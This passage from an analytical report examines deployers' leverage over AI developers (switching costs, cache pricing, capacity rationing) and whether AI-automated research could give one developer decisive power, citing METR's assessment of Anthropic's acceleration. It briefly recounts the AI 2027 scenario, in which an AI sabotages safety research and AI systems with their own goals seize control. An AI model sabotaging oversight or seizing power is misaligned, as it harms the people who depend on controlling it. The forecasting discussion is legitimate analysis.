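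The cutback had not happened by November, when Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) put this year's corporate spending on AI at $177 billion, more than four times the previous year's. Menlo has invested in Anthropic. A general cutback would probably lower prices for everyone, but no single company could use it to bargain for a concession.

### Switching to another model

A deployer that can switch models can threaten to leave its developer without giving up AI. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers reach hundreds of models through one connection, they can try a rival model by changing little more than a setting. OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026) reports that the marketplace handled 5.4 trillion tokens in the first week of December 2025 and 250 trillion in the last full week of November 2026. Over the same period, the share of tokens going to open-weight models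 rose from 31% to 78%.

Spending shifted to open models much less than usage did. Closed models still receive nearly three-quarters of what customers spend on the platform, so a token from a closed model costs roughly ten times as much as one from an open model. Total spending there rose 8.4-fold between early January and late November, so spending on closed models must have grown at least sixfold. Customers seem to have given open models a lot of additional work while also spending more on closed ones.

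OpenRouter acknowledges that it covers only part of the market. The hosting company Fireworks alone processes more tokens than OpenRouter. OpenRouter's average prices imply that its customers spent around $30 million in one week in mid-November. At that rate, their annual spending would be about 1% of Menlo's figure. Those customers are also unusually free to switch. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) describes them as app developers who want that option. Large enterprises with negotiated contracts are absent from OpenRouter, and companies that have already validated a model inside their own systems switch more slowly.

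Even firms that can switch models often stay with one. Fradkin (2025) found that apps commonly use several models at the same time. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of firms using more than one model in a month doubled to about 50% between mid-2023 and mid-2025, but most of those firms still gave a single model over 90% of their use. They were probably trying out alternatives more than relying on them.

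Deployers also can't get a better list price for a closed model by shopping around. Demirer and colleagues found that closed models cost almost the same from every cloud that sells them, apparently because the developers' contracts require it. Prices for the same open model varied widely by host, and some open models had more than 20 hosts. A deployer can therefore play two hosts of Kimi K3 off against each other more easily than it can play Amazon off against Google for Claude.

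Lower prices alone did not attract much use either. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) found in OpenRouter's earlier data that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. That compares models of different quality, so it is weak evidence of what would happen if one developer raised its price. But customers seem willing to pay more for a model they prefer. On a similar service run by the software company Vercel, which is designed to make switching between developers easy, Anthropic took 65.1% of spending in July 2026 with 30% of the tokens, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic is the 'Apple of AI'*. Its tokens therefore cost about 4.4 times as much on average as other developers' tokens.

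A deployer's threat to switch models works only if the alternative is good enough. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found in September that the best open model scored three points below the closed leader and cost 60% as much. Both kinds could do tasks that take a person less than eight hours. Open models still lagged on tasks of eight to twelve hours, so the deployers with the longest tasks had the weakest alternative.

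Some deployers switch developers to save money. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites a report that the startup Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. But in 2025, VentureBeat's *Anthropic revenue tied to two customers as AI pricing war threatens margins* described many enterprises upgrading to the newest models within weeks, whatever the price. OpenRouter suggests this may be changing, because its customers' spending has grown more slowly than their use since early October.

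### Data, customers and licences

Only Tiller, the invented bank, has its loan records, but Larch could probably use another bank's records to teach its model about lending. If Larch's terms allow it, Tiller can forbid Larch to keep its data and lose little by doing so. But the model still needs access to the data to check Tiller's loans.

Anthropic may already have lost some business over its data terms. Mowshowitz lists the data-retention terms of its Fable models among the reasons for its slower third quarter, along with complaints about several Opus models and strong competition from OpenAI's Astra. It's hard to say how much each contributed.

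Tiller also knows how its staff handle unusual applications. Much of this knowledge is unwritten, and Larch would find it harder to get from someone else. But after an agent has worked at Tiller for a year, its instructions and logs will contain a good deal of this knowledge, so Tiller keeps more leverage if those records stay on its own machines.

Deployers with many customers can change which model those customers get. Investors guessed that Cursor and GitHub Copilot each brought Anthropic about $550 million in 2025, and either could have steered its users to OpenAI or Google. Anthropic is partly protected because it can sell directly to programmers through its own agent, Claude Code. The clouds bring in nearly half of Anthropic's revenue and have more customers to steer, but if Amazon stopped selling Claude, many of its customers could buy it from Anthropic or Google instead.

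A banking licence mostly protects Tiller from being replaced. Larch can't start lending next month, but it doesn't need Tiller's licence as long as some other bank will buy its model. Tiller's position would be stronger if very few firms held such a licence, or if all the licensed firms refused the same terms. The licence can also weaken Tiller's threat to leave Larch, because if its regulator expects evidence that a model is safe for lending decisions, Tiller has to produce that evidence again for every new model.

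### What long agent runs do to switching

Agents sent 19% of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2025 and 79% in November 2026. OpenRouter identifies agents by how customers use their access keys, so a person may be closely supervising some of these agents.

| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per request, October | 86,200 | about 3,500 |
| Turns per conversation, October | 112 | 6 |
| Requests that use a tool, October | 80% | 1% |
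| Price per million tokens, week of 9 November | $0.12 | $0.41 |

If each turn is one request, an agent's conversation costs about $1.16 at these rates and a person's costs less than a cent.

An agent rereads its earlier instructions, files and results at every step. Suppliers store the processed text in a *cache* and charge less to reuse it, on average about an eighth of the price of new input on OpenRouter. A rival supplier doesn't have this cache, so a deployer that switches in the middle of a job has to pay the rival to process all the earlier text again.

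Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services*, compared the cost of the next step on a DeepSeek model that had cached a history and a Qwen model that had not. The step cost about 13 times as much on Qwen when the history was 10,000 tokens long, and 25 times as much at 100,000. At Qwen's list price, though, moving the 100,000-token history cost less than two cents, which was 44% cheaper than sending it to DeepSeek afresh.

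The gap exists mainly because DeepSeek charges only 2% of its normal price for cached text. A supplier can therefore discourage customers from leaving mid-job without raising any price. This mostly affects deployers that want to pick the cheapest model for each step. A deployer that waits until the job is finished to switch loses little, because the next job starts with mostly new text anyway.

Preparing for a new model takes much more work. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* lists agent tools with permissions already set up, connections to other software, prompt libraries, and internal tests tuned to how one model behaves. Longer runs add to the work, because an agent that takes 112 steps and can change files needs testing at every kind of step, whereas a model that answers single questions can go wrong in only one place.

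Suppose Tiller pays Larch $2 million a month and a rival offers to charge 20% less. Switching would save Tiller $400,000 a month, but rebuilding and testing its agents would cost $1.2 million, so it would take three months to break even. If Larch released a better model after four months and Tiller moved back, Tiller would have saved $400,000, less the cost of moving back. In 2025 the leading model on OpenRouter typically kept its place for only a few months, so deployers had many models to choose from but little time to recover the cost of switching.

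### Rationing and priority

As AI work needs more inference, what a deployer can get done depends more on its budget. Sacra reports that just over 11,900 customers who pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year provide 74% of its revenue, an average of about $2.2 million each. The other 40 million or so customers average about $230 a year. Claude Fable 5.1 cost $7.63 a task in September's tests. At that price, the larger sum buys about 290,000 tasks a year and the smaller one buys 30.

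Suppliers can also limit use directly. In May Anthropic temporarily raised Claude Code's weekly limits by 50%. On 29 August it announced that from 14 September the limits would be permanently 25% above their level before the May increase. As paddo (2026) explains in *The Raise That Is a Cut*, this cut subscribers' existing limits by 17%, with about two weeks' notice.

Small buyers may not even have a right to a fixed amount of usage. Some subscribers have sued Anthropic for advertising "5x or 20x more usage" on its Claude Max plans. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says*, reports that a judge let key claims proceed in November and dismissed others. Anthropic argues that its terms contained no such promise, according to Law360's *Anthropic Says It 'Never Promised' Fixed Claude Usage Rates*.

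Large buyers can negotiate. Kahn reports that Anthropic increasingly offers enterprises cheaper tokens if they sign multi-year contracts with minimum payments they can't cancel. A deployer that signs gives up most of its power to withhold revenue, so it would do well to ask for guaranteed capacity as well as a discount.

Such guarantees can make a shortage much worse for everyone else. Suppose Larch can handle 100 million tasks a month and its customers want 130 million. It guarantees 70 million to those who pay for priority. The others want 60 million and share the remaining 30 million. If Larch then loses a tenth of its capacity, the priority customers still get their 70 million, but the others get only 20 million, a third less than before. Larch can charge more for priority as the shortage gets worse.

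### A large deployer with chips and a small one without

Alder, an invented software company with its own data centres, pays Larch $15 million a month, a tenth of Larch's revenue. Alder keeps an open-weight model tested and ready, and could move four-fifths of its work to its own chips within two weeks. The rest needs Larch's better model, so Alder can threaten to withhold $12 million a month. Larch would make up that loss in about three weeks if its revenue were growing by 45% a quarter, or in about five months at 5%.

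Alder's threat to leave Larch also depends on what else Alder could do with its chips. If it could rent them out for $14 million a month, using them to replace Larch would cost it $2 million a month more than it saved. If a glut of chips lowered the rent to $8 million, Alder would gain $4 million a month by leaving, and Larch would have good reason to offer a discount.

Microsoft is probably the closest real case, since it owns GitHub, whose Copilot may have been one of Anthropic's two largest customers. Microsoft's right to run OpenAI's models matters as much as its chips, because it would need a good enough model to run in its data centres to replace Claude.

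A small law firm that pays Larch $3,000 a month has nothing comparable. Suppose an open-weight model good enough for its work needs eight B200 chips. At the late-November price of $9.52 an hour each, the chips would cost about $56,000 a month, even if they sat idle every night. It would be cheaper to buy the same model by the token from a host that spreads the cost of idle hours across many customers. The number of such hosts on OpenRouter rose from 78 to 131 in a year, so the firm could quickly switch from one host to another. The firm can therefore leave Larch if it dislikes the terms, but it can't make Larch change them.

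Alder has the same problem with the fifth of its work that needs Larch's better model. Alder's chips can run only the models it has the weights for, so they would not help if Larch stopped selling that model.

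## The argument that the best model's self-improvement will dominate

If a developer stopped selling its best model, compute owners would have the same problem as Alder. The rival forecast is that the best model will keep pulling ahead of the models these owners can get, because it will do much of the research that produces its successor. The argument has four premises.

1. AI can do most of the work of AI research.
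2. Better software speeds up further research by more than new ideas get harder to find.
3. The leader's gains do not reach its rivals quickly.
4. The leader can turn a large lead in capability into power over others.

If the third premise is false, everyone soon has equally good models, and the advantage may go back to whoever can run the most copies. If only the fourth is false, the leader has a far better model than anyone else, but a compute owner or a government can still make the leader accept their terms.

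### AI as the research staff

In the July statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) describe AI systems as an increasingly integral part of research at those companies. Some observers take this as a sign that full automation is coming, though it has not happened yet. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) quotes Amodei as writing that AI cannot yet build its successor without any human involvement, but may be able to in the near future.

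Eli Lifland, who builds forecasting models at the AI Futures Project, divides AI research into coding and *research taste*, which covers choosing experiments, interpreting them and setting a direction. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), he recalls that in the group's model, unlimited coding labour would speed up software research about 15-fold if taste stayed as it is today. The company could write any program immediately, but it would still have a limited number of chips for experiments and would be no better at choosing which experiments to run. Better taste would let it learn more from the same chips. METR's finding that models still design useless evaluations therefore weakens the first premise more than their coding skill supports it.

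Automated AI researchers could be numerous. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that the compute used to train a frontier model could then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and many millions within a few years. But the first AIs to match human experts might need to think for far longer than the experts do. If they need thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one, ten million copies would do the work of a few thousand people.

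### When the loop speeds up

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the software feedback loop, in which better AI enlarges the research workforce and that workforce builds better AI. Whether the loop speeds up or fades depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find.

Forethought illustrates this with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two months and two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two AIs finish it in a month and a half, but if it takes six, they need three months. The loop speeds up as long as each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before.

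Economists have an equation for this. Let A be the level of the software, measured by how much research work a fixed set of chips can do with it. A grows at the rate

g = c × L^λ × A^(−β)

where L is research labour and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour adds when everyone works at the same time, and is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas get to find as software improves.

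While people do the research, L depends on hiring. Once AI does it, L rises in step with A, because better software means more or better AI researchers on the same chips. Putting L = kA into the equation gives

g = c × k^λ × A^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, growth gets faster as software improves. Researchers usually write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β.

Each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, r is 2 and each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the last. If the first takes six months, the next three take 4.2, 3 and 2.1 months, and the tenth takes eight days. Mathematically, infinitely many doublings would fit into 21 months, so something must slow the process before then. With β = 2 instead, r is 0.5 and the first three doublings take 6, 12 and 24 months.

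### Estimating r

People can estimate r before AI takes over the research, because it is also the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. For image recognition, Epoch AI's central estimate is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Forethought lists its central estimates for four other kinds of software, from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

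None of these is a language model, and all the estimates come from periods when researchers' supply of chips was growing. In March 2025 Forethought guessed that r was between 1 and 4 for AI software as a whole, and between 0.5 and 2 if the supply of chips stopped growing. That August, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* started from the figure for image recognition and adjusted it step by step.

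| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| None (image recognition) | 1.4 |
| A better model is worth more than extra copies of the old one | 2.8 |
| Improvements made after the main training | 4 |
| No growth in compute for experiments | 3 |
| No larger machines on which to discover new methods | 1.7 |
| Researchers use up easy ideas by 2030 | 1.2 |

The result is only just above 1, and several steps are rough guesses. If a better model were worth no more than the equivalent number of extra copies, the result would be about 0.6. Forethought accounts for this uncertainty by giving a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

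The measures of research effort are also doubtful. Epoch AI's figure for image recognition uses the number of researchers in the field, which leaves out ideas from other fields and any change in how good the average researcher is. Such omissions affect r, which is roughly the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. Forethought gets an r of about 4 for algorithms in general by dividing efficiency gains of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in the number of American programmers and computer science graduates. If research effort actually grew by 14% a year, r would be 2. r could also be higher than estimated if much of the useful work came from universities, whose research grew more slowly than the companies'.

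Epoch AI suggests that most software progress may have come from better training data. If people had to write or check much of that data, having many more AI researchers would not necessarily produce it faster. The role of compute is also uncertain. Forethought assumes that labour and experiment compute contribute equally, but if labour's share were a third instead of a half, its central estimate of r would fall from 1.2 to 0.8.

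In Tadepalli's model, the self-improvement loop can speed up even though people always do some of the research, but only if two separate returns are both above 1. The first is how many times the supply of AI labour doubles when research effort doubles, and his central estimate is 1.07. The second is how many times the ceiling on research output doubles as AI learns to do more of the tasks, which he puts at 3.45. Both are needed because extra AI labour alone runs into the ceiling, and automating more tasks without adding labour only spreads the same AI labour more thinly.

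With compute and human staff fixed, 49% of his simulations end in a self-sustaining acceleration. The share rises from zero in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains to 85% in the fifth with the fastest. So whether the second premise holds also depends largely on the uncertain rate of software progress.

### How fast and how far

Similar values of r above 1 can produce very different rates of acceleration. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), a mathematical paper on the feedback equation, uses λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 as an illustration, which makes r 1.39 and each doubling about 24% shorter than the last. Forethought's central r is 1.2, yet in its model each doubling is only 3% shorter. The difference arises because Forethought assumes extra labour adds less, with twice as many AI researchers raising the pace of progress by only about 23%.

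Most of the speed in Forethought's simulations therefore comes from the initial jump, when 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, replace each human researcher. That is 900 times the labour, but the AI systems would duplicate some of one another's work and share the same chips for experiments. Forethought expects software progress to become 2 to 32 times as fast, with a central estimate of 8.

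At eight times the old pace, a developer makes eight years of software progress in one year. That equals about four years of overall progress, because Forethought assumes half of recent progress came from adding compute, and the simulations hold compute fixed.

r then affects how long the speed lasts. Even at 0.8, each doubling would take only about 5% longer than the one before, and it would take seven months for the pace to halve (ignoring the limits that software eventually reaches). A developer could build a large lead in that time although the loop was fading. Much of the debate is about whether r is above or below 1, but for leverage over the next year or two, the size of the initial jump may matter more.

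In about 60% of Forethought's simulations, the developer makes more than three years of overall progress within one year, and in about 20% it makes more than ten years of progress. For comparison, OpenAI took about three years to get from GPT-2 to ChatGPT, and another three to get from ChatGPT to its reasoning model o3. Forethought does not expect progress to become 30 times as fast without a very different kind of AI.

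These results assume that the developer never pauses to check what its AI is doing. They also assume that software can improve by another 6 to 16 powers of ten, a range based partly on guesses about how much more efficiently a machine could learn than a human brain. The jump could be smaller if earlier AI systems have already found many of the easy improvements, or larger because most developers would keep adding chips.

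New AI models also take months to train. Forethought found that this delay made little difference to its results, because a developer can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next training run. The AI Futures Project added the delay to its own forecasting model in August 2026 and found that very rapid progress became less likely.

### How a lead grows

Suppose Larch is six months ahead of a rival when its new model triples the pace of its research. Six months later, the rival reaches the point where Larch's speed-up began. By then Larch has made as much progress as it used to make in 18 months.

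The gap between Larch and its rival then depends on when the rival gets an equally useful AI researcher. The table shows the gap a year after Larch's speed-up began.

| What the rival can use for research | Gap, in months of progress at the old pace | Time the rival needs to cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Larch's model, from the start | 6 | 2 months |
| An equally good model of its own, six months later | 18 | 6 months |
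| Nothing comparable | 30 | 30 months |

In the middle case the rival is still six months behind, so comparing release dates would show no change, but those six months now contain three times as much progress. If the speed-up is all in software and efficiency used to triple each year, the compute the rival needs to make up for the gap rises from 1.7 to 5.2 times Larch's. If efficiency used to improve tenfold each year, it rises from 3.2 to 32 times.

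The gap widens further if the loop keeps accelerating. If the rival follows the same path as Larch six months later in the earlier case (λ = 1, β = 0.5 and a first doubling of six months), Larch's software is twice as good as the rival's after six months and nearly 12 times as good after 18 months.

All of this assumes that the rival has to wait. If Larch sells its best model and its terms allow it, the rival can use the same model for its own research. Larch and the rival then both move at triple speed, and the rival can cover the gap in two months instead of six. The rival can also train on the model's answers. Larch could prevent both uses by keeping the model to itself.

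Staff who change jobs take ideas with them. Suppose they bring the rival everything Larch knew on their last day, and the rival needs two months to make use of it. As long as people keep moving, Larch can't be much more than two months ahead. But if research becomes three times as fast, those two months contain six months of progress at the old pace, and if it becomes ten times as fast, they contain 20. The gap therefore grows unless leaks speed up as much as research does. Leaks might even slow down, because if AI agents do most of the work, fewer people may understand it well enough to take it with them.

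Stealing the weights is quicker, because the thief gets the automated researchers themselves. But the thief still needs chips to run them and to test their ideas. With Forethought's central values, a thief with a tenth of Larch's research compute would progress about a quarter as fast. It would catch up with Larch on the day of the theft and then fall behind again. So compute matters a good deal even in this argument, at least once a secret has leaked.

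Leaks have so far kept the best open-weight models only a few months behind the leaders, which suggests that the leaders don't have a runaway lead. But Epoch AI's measurements of that lag end in May 2026, before METR found a clear speed-up at Anthropic, and the middle case in the table also predicts a steady lag.

### From a lead to power

Three years of progress is roughly the difference between the first ChatGPT and o3. If OpenAI had already built o3 in late 2022, it would have made a lot of money, but it could hardly have dictated terms to Microsoft, whose data centres it needed, let alone to the American government. The fourth premise requires such a gap to matter much more once models are better than human experts at research, hacking and planning. That is plausible, but nobody has been able to test it.

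RAND has modelled how a lead could become what it calls a decisive economic advantage, which rivals can no longer undo through competition or changes of policy. The model compares the sides on how advanced their AI is, how widely they have deployed it, and how much hardware and capital they have, so better AI is only one of the things that can put a side permanently ahead. The sides are blocs rather than companies, and a bloc may own the chips its developers use, while Larch rents all of its chips.

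Suppose Larch refuses to sell Pylon its best model unless Pylon cuts the rent. Pylon can respond by giving Larch 90 days' notice. At eight times the old pace, Larch would make two more years' worth of software progress in that time, but it would then have nowhere to run the resulting model. Larch's best protection is that other compute owners would want it as a tenant. Whoever hosts by far the best model can share in what it earns, so even in a shortage an owner might drop other customers to make room.

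Compute owners could stop Larch if they all refused to rent to it, and a government acting alone could stop it too. Larch's leverage would be decisive only if they were too slow to act, perhaps because Larch had kept the model secret or because they already depended on the model too much to risk losing access.

### The *AI 2027* scenario

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Lifland and three others published in 2025, is the best-known story in which a software feedback loop decides who has power. Its leading developer is an American company called OpenBrain. In early 2026, AI makes OpenBrain's software progress 1.5 times as fast as it would be with people alone. A year later, AI can do nearly all the coding, and China steals the weights of OpenBrain's model. AI takes about a year to go from automating coding to being much better than the best people at every cognitive task.

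In the story, OpenBrain brings government officials in early, partly because it wants their help with security, and it does not gain power over the government. After signs that the AI is sabotaging safety research, a committee of officials and company staff votes on whether to slow down. In one ending they carry on, and by 2030 AI systems with their own goals control nearly everything and kill almost everyone. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and makes its AI safer, though Lifland told AXRP that even this ending may leave a few people with a great deal of power. Compute owners and deployers hardly matter in either ending.

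The forecast behind the last stage assumes that OpenBrain gets no more chips. For each milestone, the authors estimated how long human researchers would need without AI, then divided that time by how much AI would speed them up. As Lifland roughly remembers it, one step was three years of human work at five times the speed, or about seven months. Assuming no new chips is cautious, but the forecast also makes the generous assumption that OpenBrain already has enough chips and will keep them.

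Real developers are closer together. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic use fairly similar amounts of compute, and two of the three depend on renting it from other companies. Lifland said that a closer race would probably also reduce the gap between a company's internal models and the ones outsiders can see.

The authors have since corrected their model. The original version assumed that if AI doubled the pace of research at a given moment, software would keep improving twice as fast, even though ideas get harder to find. After this and other changes, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that outperforms top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks moved from 2028 to about 2030.

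Progress was also slower than in the AI 2027 scenario. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August, the AI Futures Project put it at 70% to 90%.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecast dates earlier again in November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They calculated from METR's estimates that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario. Even under the most aggressive version of their model, this had less than a 4% chance. They all now think AI that can replace a company's whole research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

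Lifland and colleagues are much less confident that the leader could keep its gains to itself. They think that if an American company trains such a model soon, China will probably be able to steal the recipe for training it, and maybe the weights too. In December Lifland added that America's lead over China is far shorter than the many years he thinks a safe slowdown would take. The third premise therefore looks weak when applied to competition between countries, even to people who expect the first to come true within about a year.

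## How much AI has sped up AI research so far

A developer can build a large lead if AI initially makes its research much faster, even if the feedback loop then fades. The best evidence on the size of this initial speedup comes from Anthropic, which let METR study its internal data in the second half of 2026.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned roughly 2.5 full-time staff, who were at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse the data. One team member had turned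 down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR also had scores for models that Anthropic had not released (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). It could place them on the same timeline as the public models by using the date when most Anthropic employees got access.

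The benchmark scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

That interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of models. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty varies, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. This figure includes Anthropic's models, so it doesn't measure Anthropic's rivals alone. It may differ from the Anthropic estimate because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

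In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that someone who looks only at public models could conclude that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Including the newest internal models makes that harder to argue and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

METR also weighed evidence that it could not publish. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but they would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and may not apply to messier work.

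### What AI contributed and what Anthropic redacted

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in Anthropic's training compute as an explanation. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, although other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, so AI alone would make it about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues used the same figure in their November forecast.

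Anthropic's staff disagree about how much of the company's acceleration is due to AI. Brinsa reports that one researcher told METR people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI because he attributes more of it to research compute.

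Outsiders can't settle this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the unpublished case is stronger than the published one. That may be so, but METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

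Anthropic says it redacted the details because they could help other developers go faster. A committee chair in the British Parliament asked about the redactions in November. White, who heads the company's British and Irish business, replied in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026) and declined to provide the missing material. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard to verify, and added that Anthropic broadly agrees with METR's conclusions.

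### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra's summary of the July 2026 version, the company meets it if it observes or expects capability progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and if automation is a plausible cause.

Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that AI had made research significantly faster, but not twice as fast. The private version, which METR read, was less definite. According to Brinsa, its central estimate of the speedup was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated from one of the company's leading indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast.

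In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thinks the models may already have crossed the threshold, and that the public report understated how much AI had sped up AI research.

In early November, Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra read METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already met it. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, but based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

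Under the policy, expecting the speed-up is enough. METR and the policy also use different baselines. METR compared the past year with March 2024 to October 2025, which may have been a slow period for Anthropic, while the policy uses the fastest rate the company had sustained before. Research could therefore be twice as fast as in METR's baseline period and still fall short of the doubling the policy describes.

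### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. She argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more, perhaps tenfold.

Her first step turns a speed-up in overall progress into the larger speed-up in software that it requires. If software used to provide a fraction f of all progress, and overall progress is now P times as fast, then

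software speed-up = 1 + (P − 1) / f

With f between a half and two thirds, this gives her figure of 2.5 to 3 times for a doubling. Cotra widens the range to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Next, researchers need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, in what economists call a Cobb-Douglas model:

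software progress ∝ labour^0.5 × experiment compute^0.5

Doubling the labour then raises the pace by only about 41%. Without extra compute, doubling the pace takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times.

Cotra's last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find, which growth in hiring and compute used to offset. At a faster pace the easy ideas run out sooner, but the human workforce grows no faster than before, so AI has to add more labour each month to keep up the new pace. After several months, she thinks researchers would need to be sped up about tenfold, as if each had ten working days for every day that passes. She doubts that Anthropic could have achieved this by hiring any number of people. If she is right, a rival couldn't reach the same speed by hiring either.

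The squaring in the second step makes the result very sensitive to METR's estimate. This table shows the results of the first two steps for several values of P.

| Overall progress | Software progress | Speed-up in labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times as fast | 1.5 to 1.6 times | 2.1 to 2.6 times |
| 1.7 times as fast | 2.1 to 2.4 times | 4.2 to 5.8 times |
| 2 times as fast | 2.5 to 3 times | 6.3 to 9 times |
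| 3 times as fast | 4 to 5 times | 16 to 25 times |

None of these values of P would have surprised METR. The result also depends on the weight on labour. If it were a third instead of a half, software progress three times as fast would take 27 times the labour. Cotra calls her figure very uncertain, and it seems best to treat it as what follows if progress has doubled and AI is the main reason, since it isn't separate evidence for either claim.

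### What staff report

Cotra notes that her estimate matches what Anthropic's employees reported in informal Slack polls in October. They voted with emoji, and on average they said the most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

In an earlier poll, the number was lower. Anthropic asked 130 research staff about Mythos Preview in March, and the median answer was about four times the output, according to gentic.news. Some of the rise since then may come from better models, and some from reporting an average instead of a median, since a few very high answers can raise the average. If nine people answer 5 and one answers 75, the median is 5 but the average is 12.

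People may also answer about the tasks they give to AI and forget the rest of the job. If AI does four fifths of someone's work 12 times faster and doesn't help with the remaining fifth, that person is only 3.75 times faster overall. Extra output can be worth less than it appears. A researcher who used to test the three best of thirty ideas and now tests all thirty runs ten times as many experiments, but the twenty-seven extra ones test less promising ideas.

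Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses a stricter definition of a fourfold speed-up, under which Anthropic would be just as well off with no AI if each of its staff could do four hours of work, including meetings, in every hour. Its author thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were that useful. *My picture of the present in AI*, written shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos, estimated that AI made research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast, up from 1.4 at the start of 2026.

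In its spring review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised the company's staff survey for its small sample, coarse answer options and framing of the questions, and noted that people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. The company was using the survey to argue that its model could not automate research, so these weaknesses don't always make AI look more useful than it is.

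An experiment avoids some of these problems. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. METR randomly gave each person either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

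That compares two models, not AI with no AI. But if Opus 4.6 made engineers about 1.6 times as fast, in line with the spring estimate, Fable 5 would make them about 2.9 times as fast. Applying Cotra's first two steps in reverse gives overall progress about 1.4 times as fast. Anthropic's best internal model in October may well have been more useful than Fable 5. But this was a pilot with a single task, and a script's running time is unusually easy to measure. The result fits a substantial speed-up better than a twelvefold one.

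### How much of the work Claude does

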